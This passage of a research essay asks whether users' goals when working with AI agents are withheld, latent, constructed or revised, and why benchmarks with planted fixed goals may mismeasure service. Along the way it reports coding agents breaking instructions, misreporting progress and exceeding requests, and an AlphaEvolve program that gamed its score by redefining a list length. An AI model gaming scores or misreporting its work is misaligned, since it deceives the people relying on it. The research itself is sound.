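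The print view, by contrast, was a latent intention, because almost any draft with a long recipe would have prompted her to want it. If an agent had asked her beforehand what else the site should do, she would have had nothing to add, so even an hour of excellent open questions might not have revealed it.

She has no view on whether the site should keep old versions of a recipe after its owner edits it, a question raised in the first section. If the agent gives the example of a grandmother's recipe that a cousin has overwritten, she wants every version kept. If it shows her a page with eleven nearly identical versions of the same pancakes, she wants only the latest. She would be content with either site. Her intention is constructed, because which site she gets depends on the example the agent happened to choose.

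Her change of mind about comments is a revision, because she had said she didn't want them. She might have kept her original answer if the draft had shown two strangers quarreling about cream in carbonara instead of cooks helping each other. If so, her new intention is constructed as well as revised, and a test designer who updates the answer key to "comments" has recorded only one of the two answers she could have reached.

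### A writer who wants "a unique tone"

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets one in a neutral, formal voice. It feels wrong, but she can't say why, so she suggests "maybe a unique tone?" When the model asks what type of unique tone she wants, she isn't sure. The next draft is highly personal and emotional, which is too much, and the one after that is too distant. Several turns later she realizes she wants a narrative that reveals personal things but stays emotionally restrained.

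She couldn't answer the direct question, so she wasn't withholding a preference about tone. She rejected two drafts for opposite reasons and eventually recognized the right version, which fits a latent preference somewhere between the two drafts. It fits a constructed preference equally well. Perhaps the drafts gave her the idea that tone runs from confessional to cold, and she picked a comfortable point in between. If one of them had been dry and funny, she might have ended up with a comic essay and been just as pleased.

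The story doesn't show which of these readings is right. *DiscoverLLM* settles the question by assumption, giving its simulated writer a fixed hierarchy that runs from "unique tone" through "personal but composed" to the final description. The paper acknowledges that it models discovery rather than construction, so an assistant can only bring out possibilities that the user was already disposed toward. Testing real writers would require giving one group the emotional draft early and another group the funny one. If most of the second group still arrived at restrained confession, the tone was latent.

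It is also unclear whether she disowned anything. Emotional restraint isn't an especially unique tone. She may have said "unique" only because the formal draft was dull and she had no better word, in which case she was correcting herself. Or she may have wanted something unusual and then given it up.

The case is probably mixed. Her dislike of the neutral voice seems to have been there from the first few lines, and it never changed, but her idea of what she did want formed only as drafts arrived. If the answer key required restraint, an agent would lose marks for a funny essay she would have loved. A key that required only "not neutral and formal" would match her preference, but nearly every second draft would pass.

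### Evidence that people construct preferences

The dispute about the writer has a long history in psychology and economics. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews one side of it and argues that people often form their preferences as they answer. Slovic compares these preferences to baseball pitches that "ain't nothing till I call them", as one umpire puts it in an old joke.

His main evidence is the preference reversal. Economic theory assumes *procedure invariance*, meaning that two equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets like this one, in chips worth 25 cents each:

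- The safer bet has an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The long shot has a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average (the safer one is (11 × 12 − 24) / 12 and the long shot is (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12). People chose each about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher. Some persisted in this pattern, and an experimenter could have taken money from them indefinitely by trading the bets back and forth.

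Slovic proposes that the form of the question changes what people attend to. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts at stake, while choosing draws attention to the odds. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced cash prizes with things like a week of free movies, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The pattern also occurs outside gambling. In one experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

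In consumer research, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) similarly argue in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* that people often lack well-defined preferences because their capacity to process information is limited, so they construct preferences using whatever strategy suits the task.

If the same holds for plans, the format of an interview matters. Zhou and colleagues' agent asked mostly multiple-choice and ranking questions about a website. A real founder might rank professional readers first among three audiences, then give most of her money to general readers when asked to divide a budget among the same three. Their simulated founder is supposed to answer both questions from one document. However, Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so it doesn't cover a task like returning a water bottle.

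### Evidence that people discover them

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit psychologists' findings of preference reversals as applied to economics. They controlled for thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that participants behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study, but the reversals remained.

Plott later defended stable preferences in a different way in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His *discovered preference hypothesis*, as Sugden summarizes it, holds that each person has coherent preferences that don't always show in their behavior. On this view, people are prone to biases in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough incentive and experience they make considered choices that reflect their underlying preferences. In the terms used here, Plott holds that intentions that look constructed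 are latent.

Some evidence supports Plott. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Preference Discovery*, which builds Plott's idea into standard economic theory, notes that errors often decline when people make the same choice repeatedly. In its online experiment, people learned their tastes as predicted, though with even more error than the theory allowed for.

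However, Sugden and his colleagues found that departures from standard theory often survived repeated experience with real incentives. Kahneman objected to Plott's method, which assumes that people have a hidden rationality even when their behavior fails to show it, and so needs psychology only to explain mistakes. The markets that eliminated preference reversals may have revealed preferences people already had, or their harsh penalties may have taught people to be consistent.

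Whether preferences settle in the long run may not matter much for a test of AI agents. Plott's conditions for settled preferences are repetition, feedback and consequences for mistakes, and someone who commissions one website in her life has none of them. Even if she would have a settled preference after ten websites, she won't have reached it when she answers the agent's questions about her first.

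Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow*, takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that context often shapes choices, but thinks researchers have drawn sweeping conclusions from somewhat unusual tasks. People find it hard to judge an attribute in isolation, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. But he argues that they also have inherent preferences, which make them receptive or unreceptive even to things that don't exist yet. These preferences matter most when people experience the object. For example, a shopper may learn much more about a pillow by sleeping on it than by reading that it is "medium".

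If Simonson is right, showing people a draft is more informative than asking them a question, because their answers about an imagined website may depend on the wording, while their reactions to a working page depend more on what they themselves are like. *The Synthesis of Preference* agrees that the case for constructed preferences may have gone too far. *Preference construction and preference stability* replies that construction is compatible with stable preferences, that context can influence how people experience a thing as well as what they predict about it, and that the term "inherent" is unclear. If context does influence experience, a person who sees the emotional essay first may read the restrained one differently.

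Neither side has shown that all unformed preferences are of the same kind, so it makes sense to run the order test on the particular question. A person's need for a print view could easily be latent while her taste in home pages is not.

### Problems that change along with their solutions

In the experiments above, people say which of several fixed options they prefer. Design research covers work where the options, and even the questions, don't exist at the start.

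Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) follows an architecture student, Petra, who is designing a school on an awkward slope. Her six classrooms are too small to work with the site, so she combines them into larger L-shaped units. This places neighboring grades together, and she remarks that it is closer to what she wanted educationally anyway. Schön argues that designers make a move, notice consequences they didn't intend, and let those consequences change what they are trying to do. Petra's "anyway" could mean that she recognized an old wish or that she formed a new one and believed she had held it all along, and the conversation alone doesn't show which.

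Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross found a similar pattern in *Creativity in the Design Process* (2001). They asked nine experienced industrial designers to think aloud while designing a litter system for Dutch trains. Typically, a designer got an early idea for a solution from part of the brief, and that idea changed how they saw the problem. They then restated the problem and adjusted the idea to fit. Dorst and Cross call this the *co-evolution* of problem and solution.

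Co-evolution is a more serious difficulty for planted goals than a missing answer. For example, once the agent has built the feature that lets only family members open certain recipes, someone has to decide what a son-in-law can see after a divorce. That question arises only from this particular solution, so its absence from the original request wasn't an omission. Even a carefully written list of requirements can't be complete in the sense that determinacy requires if it is written before the work.

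Researchers in other fields have long treated unfinished aims as normal. The information scientist Nicholas Belkin argued in 1980 that people search because they sense a gap or conflict in what they know, which he called an *anomalous state of knowledge*. They usually can't specify what would resolve it, because that would require some of the knowledge they lack. He concluded that a search system should ask people to describe their problem rather than name the document they need. Such a searcher has a stable purpose but no list of requirements. If she recognizes a useful article when she reads it, her want was latent. The article may instead change what she thinks her problem is.

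The philosopher Michael Bratman went further and argued that it is reasonable for intentions to be incomplete. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which are typically partial. Someone can decide today to build a family recipe site and leave the details until she knows more. The plan still guides her by raising further questions, such as who should have an account, and by ruling out options that would defeat it, such as a site her grandmother can't use. Bratman also thinks people shouldn't reconsider their plans casually, though they can still change them. Someone who insisted on settling every detail before starting would be planning badly, given how little she can foresee.

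### The argument against planted goals

These theories support an argument against using planted goals to measure service to users:

1. In open-ended work, real intentions are often not determinate, prior and stable.
2. A planted goal is all three.
3. A score against a planted goal measures service to a user only as far as the goal matches what that user wants.
4. So in open-ended work, a high score may not mean that the agent served the user well.

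A calculation shows how the conclusion can be true. Suppose all the problems described in the first section happen to the same person. She never forms a view on star ratings, she comes to want a print view, and she changes her mind in favor of comments. The agent from that section delivers the same site, which again scores 0.7. At the end she has a view on nine of the ten subjects, and the site matches her view on five of them, or 0.56.

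Another agent builds the same site but shows her a draft, then adds the print view and the comments. It gains a point for printing and loses one for comments, so its score is also 0.7. Yet its site suits her on seven of the nine, or 0.78. The planted goal rates the two agents as equal. (Her final wishes are a fair standard only if the agent didn't talk her into them, which a later section takes up.)

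The claim most in need of evidence is that real intentions often lack the three properties. The experiments on bets, sweaters and theater tickets show that people can lack settled preferences, but not how often this happens when someone works with an AI agent. The next section takes up that question. The theories also differ on the kind of failure. If Plott is right, most unformed intentions are latent, and the answer key can be correct about the finished work. The errors would then be mostly in scores for the conversation, such as credit for asking questions that a real user couldn't have answered. If Slovic is right, the answer key is sometimes arbitrary.

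The claim about planted goals holds by design, with minor exceptions. Disagreements among Zhou and colleagues' annotators suggested that even a long document leaves some questions open. Newer simulators also relax some assumptions. *DiscoverLLM* and Saracay and colleagues' shopping benchmark let intentions form during the conversation, but in both, the final answer exists before the agent's first message and users never abandon an intention.

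Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find the same assumptions well beyond tests with simulated users. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they object that training AI systems on human rewards treats preferences as static, complete and independent of context. They argue that once a person's preferences change, or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what aligning a system with them would mean. They propose judging a general assistant by the standards of a good assistant instead. A test would then check whether the agent behaved as a good web designer would, which includes showing drafts and mentioning backups, rather than whether the site matches a list. But people would have to agree on those standards, and the result would be harder to score than a list.

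There are two good replies to the claim that a score measures how well an AI serves the user only if the planted goal matches what the user wants. One is that a broad aim can stay fixed while the user fills in its details. Bratman's account supports this, and so does the recipe case, where the user changes her mind repeatedly but always wants a place where her family can share recipes. A planted goal could state that aim and leave the rest open.

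That would avoid most of the trouble, but the answer keys described so far consist largely of details. Eight of the ten requirements on the recipe list could be different without changing the broad aim. If the testers removed them, almost any competent recipe site would pass, and the test could no longer distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. Broad aims can also change. A user who sees cooks answering each other's questions may decide that she wants a community rather than an archive.

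A better version of the reply would split the key into two parts. Requirements that the user would insist on in any conversation, such as keeping private recipes private, stay fixed, and an agent that violates one fails. For everything else, the test accepts any choice that fits the fixed requirements and that the user endorses after seeing the alternatives. This takes more work, because someone has to use the order test to find out which requirements are fixed.

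The other reply is that a planted goal doesn't need to match any particular person's, because it is an exercise, like a driving test on a route the learner has no reason to travel. An agent that can find out and satisfy a thousand invented lists has shown that it can listen, remember and follow instructions, skills it will need with real users whatever their intentions are like.

This is largely right about withheld intentions, but tests of those show little about how an agent handles latent or constructed ones. There, the agent has to choose which examples to show, explain options the user has never heard of, and notice when a new answer contradicts an old one. When the simulated user can state every requirement on request, showing examples reveals little that a well-chosen question wouldn't reveal faster. Agents trained or selected on such tests may therefore learn to ask questions when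 a draft would help the user more.

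## How often real users change or discover their goals

Records of people doing their own work with AI systems suggest that users constantly refine details but seldom replace the main goal. It is much harder to tell whether a detail that comes up late was in the user's mind all along.

### Coding sessions from volunteers

Much of the evidence comes from programmers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on sessions gathered through Entire.io, a company whose free tool saves a developer's conversations with a coding agent alongside the resulting code. Developers choose to install the tool, and some publish the saved sessions with their projects. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

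Language models assigned the labels. One model read each user message, with the conversation before it, and decided whether the user was pushing back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. Another model read each session as a whole and sorted the user into one of four types:

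- An *expert nitpicker* gives precise corrections while the goal stays the same.
- A *vague requester* gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent.
- A *mind changer* shifts the overall goal or contradicts earlier instructions.
- *Other* covers sessions that are too short or unclear to judge.

Expert nitpickers were the most common type. The team counts a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Mind changers made up 4.6% of these sessions and 8.0% of the rest. Vibe coding accounted for 41.1% of sessions, so mind changers made up about 6.6% of all sessions.

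Together, these figures suggest that refinement is common and changes of goal are rare. If users who changed their minds had sessions of average length, they would account for only about a seventh of all pushback, even if they pushed back on every turn. Most pushback must therefore come from people whose overall goal, in the model's judgment, did not change.

The model that assigned user types matched human experts on only 69 of 100 sessions. If mind changers were as rare in that sample as in the whole collection, the sample contained about seven, too few to show how well the model recognizes them. But even if the model missed half the mind changers and labeled nobody else as one, their true share would be about 13%.

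The definition of a mind changer matters more than the error rate. The model had to pick the dominant pattern in the session and avoid giving too much weight to one incident, so someone who changes her mind about comments on a recipe site but otherwise keeps to her plan would probably not count. But the instructions also favored the label whenever a user pursued more than one goal or topic and the goal changed, which may catch people who finished one job and started another. In the published example, a developer wants to hide a command from users and then decides to remove it, which isn't a change of goal if the goal was to stop people from using the command.

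The 6.6% is a rough measure of sessions in which the user mostly changes course. It is not a count of revised intentions, some of which are in the pushback figure. The "correction" label covers users who supply missing information as well as users who change their minds, such as one who writes "on second thought, skip the tests." A request to make a button blue counts as normal progress, even if the user only decided they wanted it blue after seeing it.

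The collection also misses some changes of goal, because the tool doesn't publish a session if the developer abandons all of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues mention this because it inflates their success rates, but it would also exclude sessions in which a developer saw the first version and realized that she didn't want the feature.

Someone who lets the agent decide may never form a view that could change, so the lower share of users who change their minds in vibe coding doesn't mean that they know better what they want.

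### Why developers push back

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind pushback in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies share some evidence. The rest came from a tool that exports chat histories, and most of those sessions took place in code editors.

A language model extracted 29,896 episodes in which developer and agent seemed to be at odds. A second pass discarded almost half of them as unsupported by the conversation, often because the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. In 38% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and 44% of those misreadings began with a gap in the request. For example, an agent asked to split a long list into pages might build endless scrolling instead.

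These misreadings of incomplete requests make up about 12% of all episodes. In most of the others, the agent ignored instructions, wrote faulty code, misreported its progress or did more than the developer had asked. A planted goal could represent most of these situations well, since the developer's wishes were already clear.

However, the team's list of causes does not include developers changing their minds. The team first had a category for inconsistent instructions, but merged it with underspecified instructions because it covered only 0.11% of episodes. Developers openly contradicting themselves therefore seems to cause few breakdowns. Quiet changes of mind would not appear in the data if the agent simply did what the developer now asked.

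Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per hundred turns in command-line sessions and 13 in editors, far below the 46 pushbacks per hundred in SWE-chat. The rates aren't directly comparable, because one episode can last several turns and the extraction left out doubtful cases by design, but part of the gap probably reflects ordinary refinement that neither side would call a failure.

The team also summarizes an earlier paper by Tang and others, from the same year, on 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers rarely specified a task upfront. They refined their requests turn by turn and often changed direction as they saw what the agent produced. A developer can change direction without changing the goal, so this may be consistent with the small share of mind changers in SWE-chat. For example, a developer who asks for a different database because her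 recipe search is slow has changed the plan, but she still wants people to find recipes.

### Mathematicians who knew the problem but not the score

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied people whose main goal was unusually clear. Eleven mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores each new version. Over three months, the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on research problems they chose. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed them and analyzed their messages and settings.

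The team uses *intentmaking* to mean discovering, defining and refining an experiment's goals by working with the system. In earlier trials inside Google DeepMind, users typically started with a clear objective, such as packing as many spheres as possible around a central one, but didn't know how to express it in a form AlphaEvolve could pursue.

In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape using as few flat slices as possible. The score counted only whole slices, so it didn't measure progress from six slices toward five. A team member suggested giving credit for five slices that cut almost every edge. The mathematician replied that the 99% case was very different from the 100% case, and the team member then proposed a heavy penalty for each missed edge. The scoring rule changed several times in a few messages, but the objective stayed the same.

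Other rules came from watching the system cheat. One program raised its score by redefining the length of a list. A mathematician would certainly object to this, whatever else she had seen first, but she could hardly have listed the trick beforehand. Her objection is a good example of a latent intention because it came from her original aim, yet no opening interview would have revealed it.

In *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, the usability specialist Nielsen takes the study to show that the user's goal evolves. He divides intent into the broad ambition, the criteria that make it workable, and the exact form that a machine can optimize. The published examples show the criteria and the exact form changing, but not the ambition, which suggests a narrower reading than his. A test designer could therefore safely plant "cut every edge with as few slices as possible", but should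 not plant the mathematician's first scoring function.

The study didn't measure how often participants gave up an objective, and it had no comparison group. The team had built the interface it was evaluating. Participants didn't face strict limits on computing, so they had little reason not to try half-formed ideas.

### What people thought while they typed

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded people's thoughts as well as their messages. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose two everyday tasks to do with a chatbot and had ten minutes for each. Participants also wrote notes, hidden from the chatbot, explaining why they had sent a message or how they felt about a reply.

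On the surface, the conversations resemble the coding sessions. After the first request in each conversation, about 76% of messages extended or built on the earlier task and 17% started something new. Another 4% retried or revised the earlier request, and 3% asked for a variation on it.

The notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages alone revealed 450. Users mostly carried on with the task whether or not they liked the reply, so "now do the next part" in a log could come from a satisfied user or from one who has given up on the last part without saying so.

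A user's message can be misleading about when they formed a goal. One participant asked what to do on a trip to Paris and received a five-day itinerary of about 1,500 words. The next message began "i meant to say what are the top 3 things," as though the participant had wanted a short list all along. But according to the participant's private notes, they were first curious about what the AI would suggest, then found the answer overwhelming. The wish for a short list probably formed, or at least became clear, when they saw the long one.

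Another participant asked for a three-day workout plan. The chatbot added unrequested nutrition advice, including a target of 2,200 to 2,500 calories a day. The participant complained about the extra material in a private note, but the next message asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories without lactose or eggs. The lactose intolerance and the dislike of eggs must have existed beforehand. The calorie figure probably came from the chatbot, and the wish for a diet plan may have too. If so, the message contained both withheld and constructed intentions.

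Someone else wanted help fitting university, freelance work and hobbies into the day. Several messages in, they added that people at home kept interrupting them to ask for favors. According to the note, they had just remembered this when a solution seemed close. The problem was old, but an open question at the start might not have brought it to mind.

One beginner did revise a goal, which was to play classical and jazz piano within a month. The beginner accepted the chatbot's explanation that this was unrealistic and changed the deadline, but insisted on keeping to those two styles.

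These notes have limits too. People who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt tidier intentions, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The team waited until after each task to ask participants what they had expected from the chatbot, so there is no earlier record to compare with the final request. The team also didn't deliberately vary the chatbot's replies, so the study can't show whether the Paris traveler would have wanted three suggestions if the first answer had listed six.

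### Judges whose standards move

People who grade AI outputs can also change their standards as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports a study of nine industry practitioners who used a tool for building automatic graders. The tool suggests criteria and asks its user to grade some outputs by hand. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out their criteria, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen.

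Drift can have several causes. A judge who adds a rule against invented quotations after first seeing one probably already held that standard without having stated it. A judge who marks down long answers because the first twenty were short may have formed the standard from the sample. A third may just be tired and grade the same answer differently in the afternoon. A study of nine people can't show how common each cause is.

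People's standards sometimes stop changing as they work. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers developed categories for agent failures by reading records, labeling them and revising the categories. They revised four subcategories in the second round, merged one in the third, and then saw no need for further changes. This doesn't show that the final categories were implicit from the start, because two researchers who began with a different hundred records might have settled just as firmly on another set.

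This matters for the experts in a sandwiching experiment. They may not fully agree with a checklist they wrote before seeing any work once they have graded the results, and one they write afterwards may be shaped by the outputs they happened to see. One remedy is to run the order test from the previous section on two groups of experts, then have them regrade the first few outputs without seeing their earlier marks. If the groups agree but both have become stricter about the early outputs, the experts have probably learned what they cared about. Scattered changes in the marks would suggest carelessness.

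### Why logs can't identify the kind of intention

Suppose a user sees the first draft of a recipe website and writes, "please add a print view." The log would contain the same message whether the user had wanted a print view from the start, realized they needed one when they saw the draft, got the idea from a blank space where a button could go, or changed their mind after saying outside the conversation that nobody prints recipes anymore.

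The high rate of pushback doesn't show whether developers start with complete goals or work them out by looking at drafts, because either would lead to frequent corrections. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so a developer who started with ten firm requirements would have to raise most of them herself, perhaps after noticing that the agent had ignored them.

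The timing of interruptions is equally ambiguous. Claude Code can write a plan before it starts coding, and the step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of the agents' actions in SWE-chat but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Some users must have stopped the agent because the plan ignored a requirement they already had. Others may have understood what they wanted only after reading a plan they disliked.

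Careful readers often can't work out the reasons either. Tang and colleagues could not determine from the log what caused 26.85% of their episodes. On a sample of 100, two researchers agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. The episodes were visible failures, which should be easier to explain than an ordinary request for one more feature.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, finds that systems often help to shape what users want but almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm intentions. If AI products let users mark a choice as "just trying this," a later reversal would be easier to interpret.

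### Studies that could separate the four kinds

Researchers can learn more by arranging part of the conversation than by collecting more logs. Some useful designs, including the open question and the order test from the previous section, are:

| Design | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people to write down their wants before they start, then compare the list with their late requests | Which late requests they had withheld, and which statements they later revised | Writing the list may lead people to form new wants |
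| Have the agent ask an open question at the start for a random half of users | How many late requests one question would have brought out | People may forget wants they already have |
| Randomly vary which draft people see first | Whether the order of drafts affects what they end up wanting | It shows effects on groups, not on a particular person |
| Ask, right after a late request, whether the person already wanted it | Whether they remember having it in mind, misspeaking or changing their mind | People may wrongly believe they wanted it all along |

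The second and third designs work well together. Suppose there are three groups of 100 people, and each person commissions a recipe site. In the first group, the agent immediately shows a draft with a long recipe, and 40 people ask for a print view. In the second group, the agent asks what else the site should do before showing the same draft. Ten people mention printing in reply, and another 30 ask for it after seeing the draft. About a quarter of the requests in the first group therefore came from people who already wanted a print view but had withheld that goal.

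The third group also gets the open question, but first sees a draft with a cooking mode that keeps the phone's screen on, and sees the long recipe page later. If 40 people still ask for a print view, the other 30 requests were probably latent. If only 25 ask, the order of the drafts determined whether some people wanted to print at all, so their intention was constructed.

Such experiments are difficult with real users because they rarely bring the same task. Researchers can instead vary something that applies to many tasks, such as whether the first answer is short or long, or which of two suitable options comes first. They could combine this with the private notes from *ThoughtTrace* and a list of what each participant wants, written beforehand. They could also have a random half of the participants skip the list, to check whether writing it influences people.

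How often users change or discover their goals also matters for replay, in which a simulated user built from an old session makes the same requests to a new agent. If the original user asked for something only because of the first agent's draft, the new agent may never show anything that would prompt that request.

### From code to writing and design

Studies of programming may understate how often people discover what they want as they work. Most developers in these studies worked on existing projects, where earlier decisions narrow the choices, and developers can run their code to find out whether it works. Essay writers have no such test and may discover their point only by drafting. Bäuerle and colleagues expect that fields where people can't check results automatically will need different tools and further research.

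In SWE-chat, users pushed back in 74% of messages about the visible parts of websites and apps, compared with about 46% of messages overall. People may push back more when they can judge the work by eye. But the rate was also 74% for messages about faulty version-control records, which have little to do with taste, and most of those messages came from Entire.io's own project. A high rate on one topic may therefore reflect an awkward project or a weak agent.

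*ThoughtTrace* covers topics such as travel, food, health and relationships as well as code. The types of private notes varied little between topics, with clear approval making up 69% to 76% of reactions on every one. This suggests that programmers aren't unusual in extending a task more often than they restart it. But the categories record why people sent a message and whether they liked the reply, not whether a goal was new. Ten-minute conversations are also too short to show someone rejecting their work the next day and starting over.

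People probably also refine their requests after seeing a result when they are writing or designing. The low rate of complete goal changes is less certain to apply there, because the coding tool and the short tasks both leave out many of the occasions on which people abandon a goal. A study of how often essay writers do so would need to follow them for days and keep the drafts they threw away.

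## Simulated users whose goals unfold over the conversation

People in these records often worked out a detail only after seeing a draft. A simulated user who can recite every requirement on request can't behave like that. Three designs from 2026 change what the simulated user can say, and when. In one, the user can't say they want something until the assistant has raised it or shown something that satisfies it. In another, the user comes to want some things only after an example or an explanation. In the third, the user corrects earlier statements and switches tasks partway through.

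### A tree of intents

Kim and colleagues, who gave the example of a writer looking for "a unique tone", build their simulated users from finished works. They take a story, a news article or a drawing and have a language model list the requirements the work meets. The model then makes the list more abstract in several passes and arranges the results in trees. "Includes an animal" might sit at the top of a tree, with "includes a pet" below it, and "includes a cat" and "set indoors" below that. One user can have several trees, for example for subject, tone and structure.

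The user starts with only a few abstract intents. Let *I*ₜ be the set of intents the user has discovered by turn *t*. The intents within reach are the undiscovered children of discovered ones:

R(*I*ₜ) = {*v* : parent(*v*) ∈ *I*ₜ and *v* ∉ *I*ₜ}

After the assistant's reply *r*ₜ, the simulator adds every intent within reach that the reply engages:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*v* ∈ R(*I*ₜ) : φ(*r*ₜ, *v*) = 1}

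Here φ is 1 if the reply asks directly about the intent or contains something that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. The user can state only the intents in *I*ₜ. Each related option that doesn't satisfy the intent adds to a running score, and when the score passes a random threshold, the intent moves one step, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. The user can hint at an emerging intent ("maybe a smaller animal?") but can't state it.

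Suppose the user asks for a poem with an animal in it, and the assistant writes one about a dog. Because a dog is a pet, the user realizes that she wants a pet. The assistant then asks, "What type of pet?" She hasn't yet discovered that she wants a cat, so she can only reply with something like "maybe another type of pet?" On the next turn the assistant offers opening lines about a cat, a parrot and a horse. She recognizes the cat and can ask for it from then on. Open questions fail in this simulator, but "Would you like it to be a cat?" would also have worked because it happens to name the intent.

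Kim and colleagues use the simulator to train assistants. The reward for one reply is

reward = |*I*ₜ₊₁| − |*I*ₜ| − min(λ · max(0, tokens(*r*ₜ) − *L*), 1)

where *L* is a length limit and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The dog poem earns 1 if it is short enough, the open question earns 0, and the three opening lines earn 1. A very long reply loses a full point, which cancels one discovery.

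The comparison most relevant to clarifying questions involves CollabLLM, a version of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to collaborate with users, mainly by asking such questions. The table gives discovery scores over five-turn conversations. The model in the last row was trained first on good simulated conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies.

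| Assistant (all based on Llama 3.1 8B) | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Instructed to help users discover intents | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Trained with the tree reward | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

CollabLLM did worse than the untrained model on all three tasks. The untrained model also did worse on all three when it was instructed to support discovery, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Given the same instructions, another small model, Qwen3-8B, offered concrete options, and its creative writing score rose from 35.2 to 39.0.

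The simulator's rules largely guarantee that open questions will fail, so these scores can't establish that such questions fail with real people. They show how much a habit of asking lowers performance if real users behave like the simulated ones. The opposite habit seems to do little harm, since the models trained with the tree reward matched or beat every alternative on CollabLLM's own simulator, whose users do have answers ready.

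The discovery score leaves out intents that every model found and intents that none found, so 42.4 is not the share of all the user's intents that were discovered. Discovering more intents also doesn't always give the user a better result. In creative writing, the finished pieces from the tree-trained Llama model satisfied 28.4% of the most specific intents that at least one model satisfied, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. In drawing, the trained model did better, with 37.0% compared with 32.5%.

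Kim and colleagues recruited 75 people online to write a story, a poem or a personal essay. Each person picked a topic from a list and worked for at least eight turns with one of three assistants: plain Qwen3-8B, the same model with instructions to support discovery, or a version trained with the tree reward. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the plain model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, these percentages correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained version and the plain model differed by one person.

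These ratings only weakly support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the simulated gains carry over to real users. Some participants wrote that the trained model seemed to anticipate what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised". Users of the instructed model felt that it wasted time before starting the task, which fits the idea that people dislike long preliminaries. The study left out CollabLLM, so it doesn't directly test whether an assistant trained to ask questions does worse with people.

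Kim and colleagues also read all 75 conversations to check their assumption that users never abandon an intent, and found a genuine reversal in four. This agrees with the low rates of goal change in the coding sessions, but these conversations averaged only about 15 minutes, so the result has the same weakness as the short chatbot tasks. Another simplification they list is that only the assistant's replies can trigger a discovery, whereas a real writer may get an idea on a walk.

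### Preferences that need an example or an explanation

In the tree, any intent within reach can come out through the right draft or the right question. Saracay and colleagues argue that what the assistant has to do depends on the kind of preference. They borrow a distinction from economists who study what buyers need to know before they can judge a product:

- *Search features* need only a question. A shopper usually knows her size.
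- *Experience features* need examples. She may not know which neckline she likes until she sees a few.
- *Credence features* need an explanation. She can't choose between viscose and lyocell without learning how the fabrics differ.

The user model, CoPref, assumes the shopper has a target item *x*\* in mind without fully knowing it. Her preferred value for each feature is the value that *x*\* has. Her preference state *S*ₜ is the set of features on which she has formed a view by turn *t*, and it starts with a few search features. A feature enters the state once the agent refers to it in a way that suits its type. Questions can bring out only search features, which examples and explanations can also bring out.

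The sweater study described earlier supports the basic idea, since none of its 25 participants answered every question directly. Fourteen asked for only one kind of help, either examples or explanations, and the other eleven asked for both. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same class for everyone. Requests for explanations were rare and mostly concerned a few features, such as shoulder style.

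The participants were acquaintances and acquaintances of acquaintances, mostly under 30. Each had to decide in one click whether examples or an explanation would help, and the study counted any answer they then wrote as a newly formed preference. It therefore shows that people often want help before they answer, but gives little evidence of how firm the resulting preferences are.

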